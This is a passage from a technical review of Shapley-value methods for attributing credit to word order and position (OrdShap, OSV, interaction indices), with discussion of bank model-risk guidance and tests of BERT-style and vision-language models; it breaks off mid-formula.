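An earlier method measured importance by position without reordering the sequence. Dickinson and Meyer (2022), in *Positional SHAP (PoSHAP) for Interpretation of machine learning models trained from biological sequences*, trained recurrent networks to predict properties of peptides (short chains of amino acids), including how strongly a peptide binds to certain immune proteins. They ran KernelSHAP on every test peptide and averaged the credit for each combination of amino acid and position. The resulting table reproduced known patterns of peptide binding.

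This suits peptides of eight to ten amino acids, where many examples have the same amino acid in the same place. But the peptides with lysine in second place are different from those with lysine in ninth place, so a difference in average credit may come from the rest of the chain. Dickinson and Meyer partly address this by testing whether an amino acid's credit changes with which amino acid is at another position. The method still can't show what would happen if an amino acid moved within a particular peptide.

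### Rearrange, then mask

OrdShap does move the features. To find the importance of feature $i$ at position $\ell$:

1. Rearrange the whole sequence at random, with feature $i$ at position $\ell$.
2. Choose a coalition of the other features, as in an ordinary Shapley calculation, and mask everything outside it.
3. Run the model with feature $i$ masked and again with it visible. The difference is its marginal contribution.
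4. Average over the arrangements and coalitions.

Write $\tilde\omega(S, \sigma)$ for the model's output after arranging the sequence in order $\sigma$ and masking everything outside $S$, and $\sigma^{-1}(i)$ for the position of feature $i$ in that order. For any one order, this is an ordinary value function, $v_\sigma(S) = \tilde\omega(S, \sigma)$, which gives feature $i$ a Shapley value $\phi_i(v_\sigma)$. The feature's importance at position $\ell$ is the average of these Shapley values over the $(n-1)!$ orders that put it there:

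$$\gamma_{i,\ell} = \frac{1}{(n-1)!} \sum_{\sigma:\,\sigma^{-1}(i)=\ell} \phi_i(v_\sigma).$$

OrdShap must rearrange the features before masking any of them. If it rearranged only the visible features, a feature that was the only one visible would always stay in its original position, and that position would count too often.

The result is a table with a row for each feature and a column for each position. Hill and colleagues summarize each row with two numbers. The value importance $\bar\gamma_i$ is the row's average. The position importance $\beta_i$ is the slope of the best-fitting straight line through the row:

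$$\beta_i = \frac{\sum_\ell (\ell - \bar\ell)(\gamma_{i,\ell} - \bar\gamma_i)}{\sum_\ell (\ell - \bar\ell)^2},$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the middle position. A positive slope means that the feature matters more the later it comes.

### Three hats, a bag and two gloves

The OrdShap paper illustrates this with someone who draws items from a pile and has to discard them until they draw a bag. After that, a hat is worth 3 and a pair of gloves is worth 2, but a single glove is worth nothing. The sequence hat, hat, hat, bag, right glove, right glove is worth zero in total.

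The ordinary Shapley values are all zero too, because no coalition is worth anything in this order. OrdShap gives the following table.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | Value importance | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each hat | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.75 | +0.3 |
| Bag | 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 2.25 | −0.9 |
| Each right glove | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

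Each hat that follows the bag adds 3. This requires both items, so the hat and the bag get 1.5 each. If a hat is at position $\ell$, the bag is equally likely to be at any of the other five positions, $\ell - 1$ of which come earlier, so the hat's importance is $1.5(\ell-1)/5$. The bag gets 1.5 for every hat after it, so its importance is highest at the first position.

The paper says in one sentence that the hats have a "strongly negative coefficient" and lose value in later positions. This must be a slip, since the same passage says that hats are worth more later, and the negative slope belongs to the bag.

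The table would be the same for the sequence bag, hat, hat, hat, glove, glove, which is worth 9. OrdShap averages over all arrangements of the same items, so their original order makes no difference. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" also have identical tables. OrdShap can therefore show how a model would respond to moving a word, but it can't explain why the model gives these two sentences different outputs.

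The cells for the original positions also don't describe the original sequence, because each is computed with one item in its original place and the rest in random order. The hats in first, second and third place have values of 0, 0.3 and 0.6, and the bag in fourth place has 1.8, although the original sequence has a value of 0.

### What the two summaries measure

Hill and colleagues prove that the value importances are SB values. In the corresponding game, the worth of an ordered group is the model's average output over all arrangements of the full sequence that keep the group's members in that order, with all other features masked. By the efficiency axiom, the value importances add up to the average output over all orders, minus the baseline. In the example, they add up to $3 \times 0.75 + 2.25 = 4.5$, which is halfway between the worst order, worth 0, and the best, worth 9. OrdShap doesn't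 divide the gap between this average and the actual prediction among the features. If there is a gap, the model's output depends on order.

Position also affects the value importance. In a test on artificial data, Hill and colleagues used sequences of ten tokens drawn from seven types, with a model that adds up the tokens' values. At position $i$, token A has value $0.1i^2 + 2$, token B has $0.1i^2$, token C has 2 and token D has 0. The other three types have the negated values of A, B and C. If a masked token counts as zero, the summaries are as follows.

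| Token | Value importance | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5.85 | 1.1 |
| B | 3.85 | 1.1 |
| C | 2 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 |

Together, the two numbers distinguish all the types, and they still did when the researchers passed the sum through a sigmoid. Ordinary Shapley values can't, because they give a B near the middle of the sequence about as much credit as a C anywhere. But B has nearly twice the value importance of C, even though B's worth comes entirely from its position and C's doesn't depend on position at all. A longer sequence would raise B's value importance further.

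The slope measures whether a feature becomes more or less important as it moves later in the sequence. The conference slides by Hill and colleagues describe it this way, taking a positive slope to mean that the feature becomes "more important when later in the sequence". The paper instead describes the slope as showing whether the model's output rises or falls as the feature moves later. The two can differ because moving one feature displaces others. Suppose a model outputs 1 if word a comes first and 0 if it comes second, whatever the other word is. Moving the other word, b, from second place to first pushes a into second place and lowers the output from 1 to 0. But b has an importance of zero in both places, so its slope is zero.

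### Two ways to estimate it

For six features, an exact calculation covers 64 coalitions in each of 720 arrangements. Each added feature doubles the number of coalitions and multiplies the number of arrangements by the new sequence length, so Hill and colleagues provide two estimators. Both sample $K$ coalitions and use a number of arrangements controlled by $L$.

The sampling estimator fills in the whole table. For each feature, it draws $L$ random arrangements and, for each arrangement, $K$ random coalitions. It records each marginal contribution under the feature's position in that arrangement. The number of model calls grows with $n \times K \times L$.

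The least-squares estimator skips the table and fits the two summaries for all features at once, which needs only about $K \times L$ model calls. It extends KernelSHAP's regression by giving each visible feature a constant $\alpha_i$ and a slope $\beta_i$:

$$\tilde\omega(S,\sigma) - \tilde\omega(\varnothing) \approx \sum_{i \in S}\left[\alpha_i + \left(\sigma^{-1}(i) - \bar\ell\right)\beta_i\right].$$

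With unlimited sampling, the $\alpha_i$ are exactly the value importances. Hill and colleagues prove this but give no such proof for the slopes, which in general are only approximate. In the hat example, the regression would give 0.303 and −0.909 instead of 0.3 and −0.9. But the regression can also miss an effect entirely. For the model from the previous section that accepts only the sequence (a, b), the true slopes are −0.5 for a and +0.5 for b, but the regression gives zero for both. It fits the slopes without using the complete sequence, and this model outputs zero whenever a word is missing.

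The paper's printed algorithms contain two mistakes that affect anyone implementing them. The sampling version divides each cell's sum by the total number of samples, $KL$, although only about one in $n$ samples falls into that cell, so its estimates are $n$ times too small. The least-squares version adds the baseline to the total when it should subtract it, as the paper's proof does.

On the models that Hill and colleagues tested, the least-squares estimator took 5 to 55 seconds per explanation, about 26 to 42 times as long as KernelSHAP. The sampling estimator took 9 to 41 minutes, so the main experiments used least squares.

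### Tests on hospital records and film reviews

Hill and colleagues tested OrdShap on two collections of intensive-care records. MIMIC-III covers more than 60,000 stays at a Boston hospital, and eICU covers more than 200,000 stays across the United States. Each record was a sequence of up to 150 tokens representing the tests, drugs and infusions of the first 12 hours. For each collection, they trained one BERT model to predict death and another to predict a stay of three days or longer. They also tested OrdShap on a smaller relative of BERT that classifies IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, with each sentence as a feature.

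For 200 test examples per model, they moved the features with the largest slopes, sending those with positive slopes to the end of the sequence and those with negative slopes to the start. If the slopes are right, this should make the model more confident in its original prediction. The table shows the average confidence as they moved more features, along with the best result from five other attribution methods and the result for random scores.

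| | eICU, stay | eICU, death | MIMIC-III, stay | MIMIC-III, death | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OrdShap slope | 0.885 | 0.963 | 0.809 | 0.808 | 0.883 |
| Best other method | 0.783 | 0.792 | 0.764 | 0.783 | 0.874 |
| Random scores | 0.761 | 0.781 | 0.752 | 0.783 | 0.870 |

OrdShap did best on every model, by a wide margin on eICU. This is good evidence that the slopes contain information about position, but we learn little from it about the other methods. An ordinary attribution doesn't indicate where a feature should go, so there was no reason to expect that moving features with positive credit to the end would help. The random scores were all positive, so they only moved features to the end. A more demanding comparison would try moving each feature to the start and to the end, and keep the better result.

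For IMDB, confidence hardly changed under any method, and Hill and colleagues conclude that the model can judge a review regardless of sentence order. This conclusion doesn't extend to word order within sentences, because each sentence was moved as a unit.

A second test checked the value importances. It masked all but the highest-ranked features, shuffled the input, and recorded how often the model still made its original prediction. OrdShap came first on all five models, but only by 0.001 to 0.007, with standard errors of about 0.01. When the test masked the highest-ranked features instead, OrdShap had a clear lead only for length of stay in eICU (0.573 against 0.614, where lower is better), and KernelSHAP did better on the film reviews. These results only weakly support preferring OrdShap, because its advantage is small and the shuffling favours it. Its value importance is an average over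 shuffled sequences, while the other methods explain the original order.

The paper also examines one patient for whom the model predicted a stay of less than three days. Rearranging the same tokens often changed the prediction to a longer stay. Potassium chloride, a common treatment for a mild deficiency, had a high value importance for the short stay and a slightly negative slope. KernelSHAP scored it relatively low, which Hill and colleagues attribute to its late position in the sequence.

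The OrdShap paper's explanation of a bedside glucose test is harder to follow. KernelSHAP gave the test a high attribution, which the paper explains by the test's position in the last quarter of the record. But the paper also says that a late glucose test indicates a longer stay. In an explanation where positive attribution favours a short stay, a late position should lower the test's attribution. The two statements are consistent only if "high" means large and negative.

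This case is limited partly because the researchers removed numerical values from the tokens, so the model received a token for a glucose test but not the result. Shuffling can also produce impossible histories, such as a treatment before the event that made it necessary. For records with several visits, Hill and colleagues describe a version with one column per visit. This version ignores the order within a visit and can use the actual dates, but it still shuffles tokens between visits.

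### How OrdShap compares with OSV

Hill and colleagues overlooked OSV when they called OrdShap the first method of its kind. Lu and Datta had already described their 2022 OSV paper as the first to define attributions for order. None of Hill and colleagues' 87 references is to OSV, and they name PoSHAP as the closest earlier work. Because they missed OSV, their experiments don't compare it with OrdShap.

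OSV's credits add up to the actual prediction minus the baseline, so they explain the sequence in the order the model received it. OrdShap's value importances add up to an average over all orders. For a ten-word sentence, the original order gets the same weight as each of the other 3,628,799. The two methods also shuffle differently. OSV keeps some features in place and shuffles the rest, while OrdShap shuffles everything except the one feature whose position is being tested.

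This makes OrdShap's slope a poor test for relations between neighbouring words, as the duplicate detectors from the previous section show. Suppose three perfect detectors receive the sequence 1 1 2 3 4 5 6 7, and masked symbols never count as duplicates.

| What the model detects | Value importance of each 1 | Slope of each 1 | Positions credited by OSV (absolute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate at the start | 0.018 | −0.010 | First two |
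| Neighbouring duplicate | 0.125 | 0 | First two |
| Any duplicate | 0.5 | 0 | None |

The slope can't distinguish the second detector, which depends on order, from the third, which doesn't. The slope is zero for every feature whenever reversing the sequence leaves the model's output unchanged, because each row of the table is then symmetrical about its middle. The full table does show a difference, because for the second detector each 1 has an importance of 0.071 at either end of the sequence, where it has one neighbour, and 0.143 elsewhere, where it has two. The least-squares estimator never calculates these cells.

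OrdShap does better than OSV's absolute version on the earlier model that outputs 1 only for (a, b) and for a blank followed by a. OSV's absolute version gives both positions zero credit, while OrdShap gives b an importance of −0.5 in the first position and 0.5 in the second, which is a slope of 1.

The words' credits in OSV equal OrdShap's value importances if every word enters OSV's game before any position does and both methods use the same mask. An asymmetric Shapley value could require the words to enter first. While they are entering, no position is known, so OSV shuffles the entire sequence, as OrdShap does. The positions then share the remaining credit, which is the difference between the actual prediction and the average prediction over all orders.

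This combination avoids a weakness of each method. Its credits add up to the actual prediction, and the positions' share reflects how much the model depends on order. For a model that accepts only one exact four-word sentence, the positions get 96% of the credit, compared with 13% under OSV's absolute version. They get no credit if the model ignores order.

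## Conceptual soundness and three tests of word order in language models

Lu and Datta developed order-sensitive Shapley values (OSV), which credit a word and its position separately, to test whether language models are conceptually sound. They took the term "conceptually sound" from US bank supervisors, who were similarly concerned about the soundness of the models banks use to approve loans and measure risk.

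### A term from bank supervision

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve (the US central bank) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on the risks of relying on models. It is usually called SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). Earlier guidance had concentrated on validation, which means checking that a model performs as intended. The 2011 version added advice on development and governance, and divided validation into three parts: evaluating the model's conceptual soundness, monitoring the model in use, and comparing its outputs with what happened.

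Evaluating a model's conceptual soundness means assessing the quality of its design and construction, including the evidence for its methods and variables. The judgement behind those choices should be well informed and consistent with published research and sound industry practice. Accurate predictions alone don't establish that a model is conceptually sound. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) warns that risk estimates can become too optimistic when the economy is doing well, and that data from such a period may not reflect harder times.

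Some of the checks the agencies recommend resemble a Shapley calculation. They advise banks to change a model's inputs slightly and see whether the outputs stay within the expected range, and to vary several inputs at once, which can reveal unexpected interactions. Shapley methods vary inputs in groups for the same reason, but they remove features instead of changing them slightly. The agencies add that "any single test is rarely sufficient".

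On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this text with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Conceptual soundness is still part of validation, but the agencies now acknowledge that examining a model's theory isn't always the most practical approach. For some models, "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may work better. The 2011 section on conceptual soundness doesn't mention interpretability. A bank could now offer Shapley values as evidence of soundness, though the agencies don't recommend a particular measure or explain how to check whether a measure is accurate.

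The new guidance is also weaker. According to the law firm Davis Polk, examiners had long treated the 2011 version as if it were law. The 2026 version has no enforceable standards, and supervisors won't criticize a bank just for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. They expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", but keeps other AI models in scope. The guidance would presumably cover a BERT classifier that scores customer complaints but not a chatbot that answers them. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin on the same guidance, announced a forthcoming request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

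In November 2026 the agency issued a framework for its own examiners, which it announced in *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026). The title is the US government's current name for AI. The OCC (2026) describes the framework as more applicable to generative and agentic systems. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that the framework lists explainability among the factors a bank may consider when classifying a system's risk, and suggests that some model-risk principles "may be instructive". The framework sets no new requirements, so neither document obliges a bank to show that a large language model is conceptually sound.

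### From design choices to learned concepts

The supervisors' definition suits a model whose designers chose its variables and can defend them. People choose a neural network's architecture and training data, but training determines which patterns the network uses. Lu and Datta therefore apply the term to what the network has learned. They consider a language model conceptually unsound if it has not learned the right linguistic concepts, even if it scores well on ordinary tests.

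They had reason to suspect that word order was such a concept. Several research groups had shuffled the words in test sentences and found that BERT and similar models did almost as well as before. In one study that Lu and Datta cite, by Pham and others, the most important word alone was enough to classify more than 60% of sentiment examples correctly. A model trained on such examples can do well without learning much about word order.

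Their procedure has four steps:

1. State the concept. For example, "the doctors visited the lawyers" doesn't imply "the lawyers visited the doctors", so a sound model has to use word order to tell them apart.
2. Compute attributions, and see how much credit goes to the words and how much to their positions.
3. Predict a failure. A model that relies on matching words should go wrong where the words match but the meaning differs.
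4. Build inputs that would show the failure, and run the model on them.

The last two steps distinguish this procedure from looking at an explanation and finding it reasonable. A failure on the new inputs is a fact about the model's behavior even if the attributions were wrong.

In 2022, Lu and Datta tried the procedure on three language tasks, using BERT and related models. These models were standard then but are very small compared with today's language models.

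### Inference: does one sentence follow from another?

The first task is natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built a test set called HANS in 2019 to catch models that answer yes whenever the two sentences share their words. It consists of templates filled with different nouns and verbs. In half of the templates, the second sentence follows from the first.

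A BERT model trained on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, did well on MNLI's own test set but got only 58% of HANS right. Always answering yes would score 50%. The model scored below 20% on the pairs where the answer is no, so it must have answered yes to nearly everything.

Lu and Datta compared this model with two attempts to repair it, both using the same architecture and neither using HANS for training:

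- The augmented model, based on work by Min and others, had extra training pairs in which the second sentence reverses the first, such as "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" and "16 El Grecos contain this small collection".
- The retrained model, from Yaghoobzadeh and others, had further training on examples that a simple bag-of-words model could not learn.

They then computed OSV for every template, replacing absent words with random words that fit the same slot. Positive credit pushes the model towards yes and negative credit towards no. The credits below are summed over all words or all positions, then averaged over the templates where the right answer is no.

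| | Original | Augmented | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HANS | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Credit to words | 1.01 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Credit to positions | −0.60 | −0.58 | −0.69 |
| Accuracy on identical sentences | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.94 |

Both repairs cut the words' contribution towards yes by nearly two thirds. The positions' contribution towards no grew by 15% in the retrained model but hardly changed in the augmented one. Lu and Datta concluded that the augmented model had become less likely to answer yes without learning to compare the order of the words.

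The contrast was sharper on the template that swaps the two nouns, as in the doctors and lawyers example. The augmented model got every pair right, but its position credit was the same as the original model's and its word credit had become negative. The retrained model's position credit had almost doubled. Ordinary Shapley values gave the same explanation for both repaired models, so both repairs would have appeared to work.

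To test their conclusion, Lu and Datta replaced the second sentence of each HANS pair with a copy of the first. Any sentence implies itself, so the correct answer is always yes. The augmented model answered no more than a third of the time (bottom row of the table). The original model scored 100%, but this isn't evidence of soundness, because a model that answers yes whenever the words match would get the same score.

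It's hard to see how a model that properly compared two sentences could fail this way. This failure supports the conclusion better than the attributions do.

The original BERT responds to word order on these templates, though not strongly enough to get the answer right. Its positions received a credit of −0.60, more than half the size of the word credit, and they would have received zero if the model ignored order. This conflicts with Lu and Datta's statement that the original BERT uses only the words and not their order.

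A shifted decision boundary is also an incomplete explanation for the augmented model's drop in word credit from 1.01 to 0.36. If the repair had lowered every output by the same amount, the credits would not have changed, because a constant cancels out of each marginal contribution. The drop could instead come from a shift applied before the model converts its scores into probabilities, or from a real change in how the model treats matching words.

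### The other half of the templates

The paper's appendix has the same totals for the templates where the right answer is yes, and they complicate the story.

| Templates where the answer is yes | Original | Augmented | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit to words | 1.26 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Credit to positions | −0.37 | −0.09 | −0.22 |

The position credit is negative for all three models, so word order pushes them towards the wrong answer on these templates. This makes it harder to interpret the earlier −0.60 or −0.69 as evidence that the models detected the swapped nouns. Part of that value may come from a general tendency to output "no" more often when sentences are in normal order than when they are scrambled.

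One way to allow for such a tendency is to subtract the position credit on templates where the answer is no from the credit on the other templates. The difference should be positive if a model uses order to tell the two kinds apart. It is 0.23 for the original model, 0.49 for the augmented model and 0.47 for the retrained one, so by this measure both repairs roughly doubled the useful effect of word order. The measure is crude because the two groups of templates also differ in wording, but it does not support the claim that only one repair improved the use of order.

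Lu and Datta acknowledge the difficulty. They write that the retrained model is "less order-sensitive" than the augmented one on these templates, apparently because its position credit rose less from the original model's −0.37, although its credit is larger in absolute value. They suggest that the augmented model had learned only that matching words in corresponding places don't guarantee a yes, and that the retrained model may still rely on matching words much as the original did.

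Their explanation is possible, but they arrived at it after seeing the results. The augmented model may instead have learned something about order along with a bad shortcut. In its extra training pairs, the two sentences contained the same words and the answer was no. A model that treated a complete word match as a sign of no would fail on identical sentences, even if it used order well elsewhere.

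### Negation: "not good" and "not bad"

The second task was to classify a sentence as positive or negative. Word order seldom matters much for this, so Lu and Datta chose a case where it does. "Not" reverses the meaning of an adjective that comes directly after it, but usually doesn't affect the adjective when it appears elsewhere in the sentence.

They tested four models that others had trained, or they had fine-tuned, on a standard set of film reviews. The models were BERT; DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT; RoBERTa, which has an improved training procedure; and StructBERT, whose designers trained it to be sensitive to word order. Because the reviews contained few suitable examples, they used a template to generate 3,072 sentences such as "The movie is not good." Half had a negation, and the other half had an adverb like "very", or nothing, in its place. All four models scored at least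 99% on both halves.

Despite these scores, the attributions differed between sentences. In "not bad", the positions of the two words got a lot of credit in every model. In "not good", they got less, and in BERT and DistilBERT they got almost none. Lu and Datta suggest that this is because "not" sounds negative by itself. A model can classify "not good" correctly by letting "not" outweigh "good", wherever the two words are. This approach fails for "not bad", which is positive even though both words sound negative.

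A model could classify "not bad" correctly by learning that the two words are positive when they occur together, in any order. This would be hard to distinguish from real negation using ordinary Shapley values, because both involve an interaction between the words. The high credit given to position is evidence that the models had learned more than this co-occurrence.

BERT and DistilBERT were predicted to mistake "good not" for "not good". Lu and Datta added one of five phrases to the end of each of the sentences without negation, producing sentences like "The movie is good not gonna lie". They also made two control sets, one with a comma before the phrase and one with the phrase at the beginning. The table gives the accuracy on each set.

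| | DistilBERT | BERT | RoBERTa | StructBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, phrase at the end | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Negative, phrase at the end | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Positive, comma before the phrase | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Positive, phrase at the beginning | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The two models with negligible position credit each lost 15 percentage points on positive sentences, and the other two lost nothing. On negative sentences, the comma and the move to the beginning both brought all four models to 100%.

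The controls are the best part of this experiment, because the phrases aren't obviously neutral. "Not as expected" could be a complaint. Each phrase appears in a fifth of the sentences, so misreading three quarters of the sentences with this phrase would account for the whole 15-point loss. But the same phrase did almost no harm after a comma, which suggests that its meaning isn't the main cause and that its closeness to the adjective matters.

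This result doesn't quite fit the attributions. If BERT were insensitive to the position of "not" relative to "good", moving the phrase to the beginning shouldn't have restored its accuracy, so BERT evidently does respond to position in these longer sentences. The low credit came from very short sentences, in which "not" is always close to the adjective, and may be a poor guide to longer ones. The attributions also didn't predict BERT's nine-point loss on negative sentences, since they had suggested that it used order properly around "bad".

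### Agreement between subject and verb

A model trained to classify sentences may never need to learn word order. Lu and Datta expected more of models trained to fill in missing words, and tested whether they choose the right verb in sentences with a distracting noun. They used two constructions:

- Object relative clause: "The surgeons that the chef likes are short."
- Subject relative clause: "The surgeons that like the chef are short."

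The model has to choose between "is" and "are". The subject and the distracting noun differ in number, so a model that matches the verb to the distracting noun will choose the wrong form. In the second construction, the distracting noun is right next to the gap. The test covered DistilBERT, two sizes of BERT, and RoBERTa.

Positions got much more credit here than in the classification tasks, as Lu and Datta had predicted. The subject pushed the models towards the right verb, and the distracting noun towards the wrong one. "That" got credit for its position but not for being the word "that", which Lu and Datta interpret as a sign that the models use it to find the boundary of the clause. This interpretation depends on which replacements were available. Replacements for absent words came from the same slot of the template, so if "that" was the only word in its slot, its word credit would be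 zero regardless of how the models used the word.

The main test compared the absolute version of OSV with the relative one, which lets words shift position together. The two versions gave the subject similar credit in one construction, but the absolute version gave it more in the other. Lu and Datta concluded that the models were partly relying on the subject being near the start of the sentence, where it appeared in every example. Such reliance would be unsound, because a subject is still the subject if the sentence begins a little later.

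They tested this by putting a symbol before each sentence, which moves every word one place along without changing the grammar. They tried 22 punctuation marks and similar characters, as well as the token for an unknown word.

| | DistilBERT | BERT-Base | BERT-Large | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in credit of 0.05 or less: accuracy before and after | 0.91, 0.86 | 0.93, 0.93 | 0.81, 0.81 | 0.71, 0.71 |
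| Larger difference in credit | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Accuracy before and after | 0.92, 0.79 | 0.99, 0.94 | 0.96, 0.92 | 0.72, 0.64 |

Every model lost more accuracy in the construction with the larger difference. Three of the four lost none in the other construction, so an odd symbol at the start doesn't by itself lower their accuracy.

The paper describes the two constructions inconsistently. In one sentence, Lu and Datta write that the difference is large for subject relative clauses and that the models rely on absolute position for object relative clauses. They then credit that reliance for higher accuracy on object clauses, but report that the added symbols did more damage on subject clauses and call those the unsound case. The prediction still holds, because in the table the larger difference and the larger drop belong to the same construction. However, the paper's account is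 not a reliable explanation of why one kind of clause is more vulnerable.

The size of the difference does not reliably predict the size of the drop. BERT-Base had a difference of 0.11 and lost 5 points, while RoBERTa had a difference of 0.09 and lost 8. A model that ignores absolute position may also have a nonzero difference, because the two versions can differ for other reasons, as they did for the model that accepts only the sequence (a, b). Comparing the differences for two constructions built from similar words is safer than interpreting either difference alone.

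### How much the confirmed predictions prove

In each test, Lu and Datta used attributions to correctly predict which model or construction would do worse. For inference, they had to pick the worse of two repaired models, which guessing would get right half the time. For negation, they had to pick the two weaker models out of four, a one-in-six chance. For agreement, four models each had to lose more accuracy in the predicted construction, a one-in-16 chance. If the models were unrelated, someone guessing would get all three tests right about once in 190 attempts.

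But the models are closely related. DistilBERT is a compressed copy of BERT, so their failures on "good not gonna lie" are closer to one observation than two. RoBERTa and StructBERT were also the better-trained models in that comparison, and someone who knew only this might have made the same prediction. Separating the two explanations would require a strong model with low position credit or a weak one with high position credit.

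The language results also lack error bars. Lu and Datta used only one trained version of each model, unlike in the duplicate tests. Sampling error in the Shapley values is probably small, because they ran the calculation until the estimates were stable. Variation between training runs is a bigger concern. The augmented and retrained models differ by only 0.11 in position credit, and two copies of the same model trained from different random starts could quite possibly differ by as much.

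Testers may not have needed the attributions. HANS came from linguists thinking about shortcuts, without any Shapley values, and checking that a sentence implies itself is about the simplest test of an inference model. The extra training pairs were also a strong hint, since they trained the augmented model to predict non-entailment when the words match. A careful tester who had read how Min and others made these pairs could have predicted the failure. Misplaced negations are also a fairly obvious test.

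The agreement test is better evidence that the method is useful. Few people would think to put a semicolon before a sentence to see whether a model can still find the subject, but comparing absolute and relative position leads directly to that test. Lu and Datta argue more generally that researchers rarely use explanations to design challenge sets, and that attributions for order can suggest changes beyond the usual swapping of synonyms. This is plausible, and the tests are easy to run once someone has thought of them.

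One could measure the benefit of attributions by giving two groups of testers the same models and the same amount of time, and showing the attributions to only one group. If that group found more failures, or found them sooner, the attributions would have been worth computing. Lu and Datta compared OSV with other attribution methods, but not with testing without attributions.

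## Tests on newer language and vision-language models

Since Lu and Datta's tests, researchers have also used Shapley methods to test whether a model combines the words that belong together, and whether a model given a picture and a question relies on the picture. Nearly all the evidence about word order in large language models, however, comes from experiments that shuffle the text without computing attributions.

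### Measuring how two words interact

An ordinary Shapley value splits an interaction between two words and adds the halves to their separate credits. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, report it separately. For features $i$ and $j$, draw a random order of entry, let $T$ be the features that enter before both of them, and take the familiar change in either one's credit from entering second instead of first:

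$$\delta_{ij}(T) = v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}) + v(T).$$

The pair's index is the average over all orders, which works out as

$$I_{ij} = \frac{2}{n} \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{\delta_{ij}(T)}{\binom{n-1}{|T|}}.$$

Each single feature gets only what it adds to the empty coalition, and the singles and pairs together add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$. In the two-coin game where both coins must show 1, each coin gets 0.25 and the pair gets 0.25. For 1 OR 1, where at least one value must be 1, each value gets 0.25 and the pair gets −0.25, because either value makes the other redundant. Pairs also include a share of any larger interactions. With three coins that must all show 1, each pair gets about 0.167, a quarter of which comes from the three-way interaction.

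Dhamdhere and colleagues expect negation to appear as an interaction between "not" and the word it modifies, and write that a network without this interaction "needs fixing". A network with the interaction may still need fixing, because a model that ignores the order of the two words can have it too.

### Syntax, idioms and speech

Singhvi, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure*, measured such interactions in GPT-2, which predicts the next token from the ones before it, and in BERT, which fills in masked words. They used Wikipedia sentences cut to 20 tokens. Each model's output is a vector with one number per possible token. They computed the interaction for each number, then divided the length of the resulting vector by the length of the output vector with no tokens removed.

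Taking the length discards the sign, so the two-coin game, where the features reinforce each other, would look like the OR example, where they duplicate each other. Singhvi and colleagues also converted the outputs to probabilities first, which creates some interaction even if each word contributes separately to the model's raw scores. The printed formulas can't be exactly what they ran, because they divide by the Shapley value of the empty set, which is zero under the paper's definition. The surrounding text makes sense if the symbol for a set's Shapley value instead stands for the average output with that set removed.

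Interactions weakened as the two tokens got further apart, and as the pair got further from the token being predicted. To separate grammar from distance, Singhvi and colleagues compared only pairs with the same two distances when testing whether tokens close in the sentence's grammatical tree interact more. In GPT-2, they interacted more in all 15 combinations of distances with a significant result. In BERT, they interacted more in five of the ten significant combinations and less in the other five.

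The paper calls the GPT-2 correlation "strong", but it ranges from −0.05 to −0.09, so grammatical closeness accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the ranking of pairs. The comparison between the models isn't stable either. *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, concluded that masked models rely on syntax more than left-to-right ones. With only one model of each type, any difference would be hard to attribute to the training method.

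The result for idioms is more convincing. Singhvi and colleagues compared expressions whose words take on a different meaning, such as "close call", with expressions whose words keep their usual meaning, such as "near miss". In both models, pairs of tokens within either kind of expression interacted more than other pairs the same distance apart, and pairs in the first kind interacted most. Words in both kinds often appear together, so co-occurrence alone doesn't easily explain the difference between them.

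They also tested the speech recognition model wav2vec 2.0 on about 20 minutes of recordings, replacing absent sounds with silence. Neighbouring sounds interacted more across a consonant-vowel boundary than between two consonants. This fits what phoneticians know, since the consonants around a vowel affect how it sounds. Consonants that resemble vowels, such as the first sound in "universe", also interacted more, with a few exceptions.

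All of these findings are correlations in small models, as Singhvi and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody has shown that removing the interactions would damage a model's grammar. The methods for measuring interactions also call for caution. In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) trained models to perfection on artificial languages with known grammars, and only some methods, in some configurations, recovered the rules.

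### Does the model look at the picture?

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and answers in text. Asked the colour of a green banana in an image, it may answer "yellow" because bananas usually are yellow. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this language-prior bias and measures it with Shapley values.

The players are the tokens of the question and blocks of neighbouring image patches. The instruction about how to answer always stays in place. Let $p_{\text{text}}$ be the model's answer probabilities without the image and $p_S$ its answer probabilities with only coalition $S$ present. The value function is

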